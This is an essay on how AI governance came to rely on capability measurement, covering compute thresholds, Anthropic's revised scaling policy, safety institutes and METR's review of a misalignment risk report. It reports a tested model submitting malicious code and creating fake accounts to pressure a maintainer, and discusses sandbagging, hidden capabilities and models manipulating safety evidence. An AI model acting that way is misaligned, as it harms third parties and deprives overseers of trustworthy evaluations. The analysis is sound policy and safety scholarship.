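Comparing objections before and after a merger would need care. Suppose safety staff objected to 40 runs in the six months before the merger and stopped 12, then objected to 10 in the six months after and stopped 8. Their success rate would have risen from 30% to 80%, although they stopped fewer runs. Researchers might now be fixing most problems before anyone had to object, as supporters of merging would expect, or staff might have learned to raise only the objections they expected to win. To distinguish the two,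 someone would have to check how many of the runs that went ahead without an objection had problems that safety staff knew about.

Records of access and resources would also show how long before each run safety staff first saw the plans, how much computing power they requested and received, and who decided their promotions. OpenAI could learn from the dispute over Preparedness by moving responsibility for biological, cyber and self-improvement risks at different times and comparing the areas that had moved with those that had not. Outside assessors already working inside the company would be well placed to examine these records, if OpenAI let them publish their findings.

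## How governance came to depend on measuring capabilities

Regulators can't follow every dispute between a company's safety and research staff, so they need facts about a model that outsiders can check. When governments began writing rules for frontier models in 2023, few such facts were available, and there was no accepted measure of how safe a model was. But capabilities researchers already recorded how much computation they used to train a model and how well it did on tests. Most AI governance researchers worked outside the companies, but they built their main tools from these two measurements.

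### Counting operations

A computing threshold is a rule that applies to a model once its developer has used more than a certain number of arithmetic operations to train it. The idea rests on scaling laws. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, including Dario Amodei, found that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as computation grows, provided the developer divides the computation sensibly between a larger model and more data:

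error is proportional to computation^(−0.05)

With ten times the computation, the error is about 11% lower. OpenAI could use this relationship to judge whether a larger model was worth the money before training it. A regulator can use it to guess, from the size of a training run, how capable a model is likely to be compared with others of its time. Kaplan, who helped develop the science of scaling, later became the officer responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, a well-known set of rules for scaling.

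Developers and regulators can estimate the computation from two numbers:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs about

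6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, was about this size. Its training compute was well above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and well below the threshold of 10²⁶ in American rules. A developer would have to train a model with the same number of parameters on about 42 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

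| Rule | Line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²⁵ | Duties since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| President Biden's executive order of October 2023 | 10²⁶ | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |

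A model above the European threshold counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise, and the Commission can also apply the label to smaller models. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties mostly concern particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and don't depend on the size of a training run.

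California still uses the American compute threshold, although the federal order that introduced it is no longer in force. The state applies its main duties only to developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a university or small company that paid for a very large training run would be exempt from them.

Computation is only an indirect sign of danger, and it gets less reliable over time. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. A model with that ability would then fall outside the American rules. Many recent models also need less computation because they use only some of their parameters for each token. If a 400-billion-parameter model uses 40 billion at a time, training it on the same 15 trillion tokens takes only 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which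 is below both thresholds. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer, and that computation isn't part of training.

Still, a regulator can learn the figure before a model exists, and a developer can't easily dispute it. A computing threshold is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to inspect, though it doesn't measure what a model can do.

### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

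Frontier safety frameworks are meant to fill that gap. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle as a set of if-then commitments. Biological and chemical weapons show how these work:

1. The company names a dangerous ability. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
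2. It tests each new model for that ability. Quick tests ask the model questions about biology. Slower ones examine whether people manage more in a laboratory with the model's help.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, or the company can't rule it out, stricter safeguards apply. For this threshold they include classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers), checks on users who need an exemption, payments to people who report jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the model.
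4. If the company can't put the safeguards in place, it stops. The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment in that case, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts.

Anthropic reached the third step in May 2025, when it turned on these safeguards for its most capable models. OpenAI came closer to the fourth when it paused parts of Astra's development in August 2026, as X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports.

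Even the timing of the tests depended on capabilities research. From October 2024, Anthropic repeated its full assessment whenever "effective compute", a measure based on scaling trends, had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements. The interval had been three months, but Anthropic found that this led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing.

Legislators then borrowed the frameworks. California, New York and the EU now expect the largest developers to publish one, although each developer largely sets its own thresholds.

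### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and gave three reasons.

The thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution. But it had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and it was unlikely to persuade them while it was unsure of the evidence.

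The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness and growth. The third was that no single company could provide some of the safeguards that later thresholds would require. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting models from the most capable state hackers, which calls that level of security "currently not possible" and says achieving it will probably require help from national security agencies.

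Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. The policy now calls for a strong argument that a model is safe, instead of listing required safeguards for future models. Anthropic also promises to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, grade itself on them, and produce a risk report every three to six months.

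Some promises to delay survive, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it can too. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation that most worries people who expect a race. In that case Anthropic must explain its reasoning, and if it relies heavily on the argument that others would create the danger anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

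Capability measurement also determines how much outside scrutiny Anthropic has to accept. Version 3.0 requires external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information a safety researcher would need. "Highly capable" meant able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic decides whether a model qualifies. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they receive the report with almost nothing removed.

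Nathan Calvin, a campaigner on AI policy, listed the new version among the ways Anthropic had fallen short, because it dropped the commitment to slow down or stop alone when the company can't show that the risk is acceptable. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Amodei's reply that the company needed the flexibility. Amodei also argued that a company has far more influence on its rivals' standards when it is at the frontier. Both have a point. A promise that Anthropic expected to break would have meant little, and admitting that it can't meet its own recommendations is more honest than weakening them. But the old policy was supposed to bind the company especially when keeping it became difficult.

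A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between 2 April and 8 July. During that period, the company changed its thresholds for both automated AI research and new biological and chemical weapons. Frequent revision makes sense when the science is changing, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to hold a company to any particular wording.

### Government testers without a right of entry

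Governments could have reduced this dependence on companies' own judgement by testing models themselves. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Safety evaluations were central to the institutes' three functions, which were research, work on standards, and cooperation between governments and industry.

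The institutes differed greatly in size. Britain's had about £100 million and dozens of researchers, including some of the best-known safety specialists. The American one had $10 million and around a dozen staff, although most of the leading companies worked in the United States.

The institutes had no power to demand models, so they relied on companies to provide them. Politico reported in April 2024 that many companies had not given the institutes their most advanced models before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said companies were waiting for Britain and the United States to agree on common procedures. Araujo and colleagues note that critics worry the institutes' closeness to industry, while productive, could affect their impartiality. A tester who publishes an embarrassing result may lose the company's cooperation in future tests. The EU AI Office is in a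 stronger position because it can demand documents, carry out its own evaluations and order changes.

The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Observers took the British change as a sign that the institute would leave questions of bias and free speech to others. Announcing the American change, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," though the American institute had never had the power to limit anyone. Its new mission was to evaluate American systems, help improve them, and guard against burdensome foreign regulation. In October 2026 it changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The international network of institutes also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, and now has "Measurement, Evaluation and Science" in its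 title.

The work changed less than the names suggest, at least in Britain. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. Few tests have revealed as much about a model's intentions, and the institute ran this one after dropping "safety" from its name. The incident also showed that a realistic test of a dangerous model can itself be dangerous.

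### METR's review of a low risk

Anthropic published its second risk report, which is 186 pages long, in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This is the risk that a model trusted with important work will act against its developer's wishes and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had overlooked for eleven months.

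Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims. The company argues first that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which they would need in order to do serious harm unnoticed. It then argues that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm.

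METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

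Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and an assessor who had seen the underlying data might have reached a different view in either direction. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR's conclusions didn't change while the company was checking the text.

Anthropic had anticipated this kind of reasoning in its February policy, which says that an early argument for ruling out sabotage by AI may "rely heavily on capability limitations". Later arguments would add more evidence about monitoring and the model's own tendencies as the risk becomes harder to rule out. METR's review suggests that the argument was still at the early stage in July 2026, when Anthropic's models were already doing a large share of the company's research.

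### Why assurance from weakness doesn't last

A simple calculation shows how much an argument from limited capabilities can conceal. For a catastrophe of this kind, a model has to be able to cause it, be misaligned enough to try, and get past the safeguards:

risk ≈ chance it is able × chance it would try × chance the safeguards fail

Each chance assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose, for illustration, that the three chances are 2%, 10% and 50%. Multiplied together, they give a risk of 0.1%, which a reviewer could reasonably call low. If the next model is much more capable, and the first chance rises to 80% while the others stay the same, the risk becomes 4%. That is forty times higher, although the company's alignment methods and safeguards are as good as before. To return to 0.1%, the company would have to cut the other two chances to, say, 2.5% and 5%, and convince a reviewer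 that it had. Convincing the reviewer is harder, for the reason Navaie gave about claims that something is absent.

Evidence that models are weak is also becoming less reliable. When models solve nearly every task in a test, the test can't show how much better the next model is. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have reached that point. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) conclude from their evaluations of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Longer and harder tasks would help, but testers need skilled people to attempt them for comparison, which is slow and expensive.

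A capable model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score would therefore be evidence of weakness only if the tester already trusted the model to try its best. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. It also had Claude review the risk assessment. The company warns in its policy that once AI systems do much of the analysis behind such assessments, reviewers will have to consider whether the systems have manipulated the evidence.

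Capability tests are still useful. A clear failure by a model performing at its full ability is good evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability, and a success is even better evidence that it has one. But a rule that requires safeguards only after a test has proved the danger will tend to take effect late. OpenAI's requirement to pause a run when staff can't show that an alarm is false makes uncertainty a reason to pause, and governments could take the same approach by requiring developers to show that a model falls short of a threshold.

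### A standards body run by the companies

Frontier companies could also agree on what counts as adequate evidence and let someone else judge it. Anthropic says in its February policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety argument and whether that argument is good enough. It suggests that standards bodies and auditors could do this voluntarily until governments provide such a system.

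Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning such a body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that their talks began before Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The proposed name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

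Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA can discipline its members because most brokers must belong to it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first. They now plan to go ahead without it. Without that oversight, a company that disliked a ruling could presumably leave, and one that never joined could ignore the rules. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea.

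Even a voluntary body could help, because three rivals that had to agree on a test for dangerous biological knowledge would find it harder to change the test quietly when one of them failed. Shared standards would also help Anthropic keep its promise to match careful competitors, which requires knowing how careful they are. But if the best tests can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, agreement among three companies won't settle the question. All three companies also sell the product they would be judging.

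### Preparing society instead

A different response is to make governance depend less on knowing what each model can do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a position between defending the status quo and expecting superintelligence to remake society. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capabilities. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence, partly because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

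They therefore recommend reforming institutions, and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is safer from a cyberattack whether the attacker used a frontier model, an older one or no AI at all. Its managers don't need to know which threshold a model has crossed. Such measures also protect people from models that fall below every computing threshold, and from developers who ignore the rules. Dobbe's argument for treating safety as a property of whole systems supports the same approach.

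Building resilience still requires some knowledge of capabilities, because nobody can prepare for everything at once. Under its policy for models that might help experts create new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to one. Tests of models can show which routes those are.

The case for resilience is weakest for the dangers that first motivated much of the safety community. Society can't recover from extinction, and preparation takes years that a sudden acceleration in AI research might not allow. Kapoor and his co-authors think organisations will adopt AI slowly enough to leave time to prepare. If they are right, resilience may matter more than any threshold. Otherwise, governments will need a way to stop a particular model, which will require knowing something about it.

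### What made governance late

Governance has fallen behind AI models, possibly in part because it is separated from capabilities research. If regulators had worked more closely with AI developers, they might have anticipated language models and prepared better tests.

The slow pace of lawmaking explains much of the delay, apart from any effect of separation. The EU began designing its rules in 2021, adopted them in 2024, and will apply some of them only in 2028. New York's law takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it. Legislators work at this speed in most fields, but AI companies now release several generations of models in the time it takes to pass one law.

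Companies and governments both keep some information about capability evaluations secret. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's study of its research. The White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities in August 2026 but decided not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Other countries can't copy a test they haven't seen, and independent researchers can't find its mistakes. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help people do it. As governance relies more on measuring capabilities, more of its best evidence will be information that companies have good reason to protect.

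Political decisions then removed or weakened tools that already existed. President Trump revoked the federal reporting rule after little more than a year, and his administration gave the American institute a new mission. A lack of expertise can't explain either decision. Anthropic blames the political climate for its own retreat, but it has also tried to shape that climate. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of California's law than the one that passed. Yet it later shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought the bill wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

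Separation had more influence on which risks governance focuses on. The first institutes specialised in the catastrophic dangers that the safety community had written about, and hired from that community. Critics complained that the institutes neglected fairness, bias and economic competitiveness. If governments had drawn on accident investigators or consumer regulators, they might have spent less on testing models in isolation and more on studying them where people use them.

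A closer relationship seems less likely to have produced much better measurements. Anthropic employs capabilities and safety researchers under the same management and can inspect its own models at any time. But in February 2026 it still could not say with confidence whether some of those models had passed its capability thresholds.
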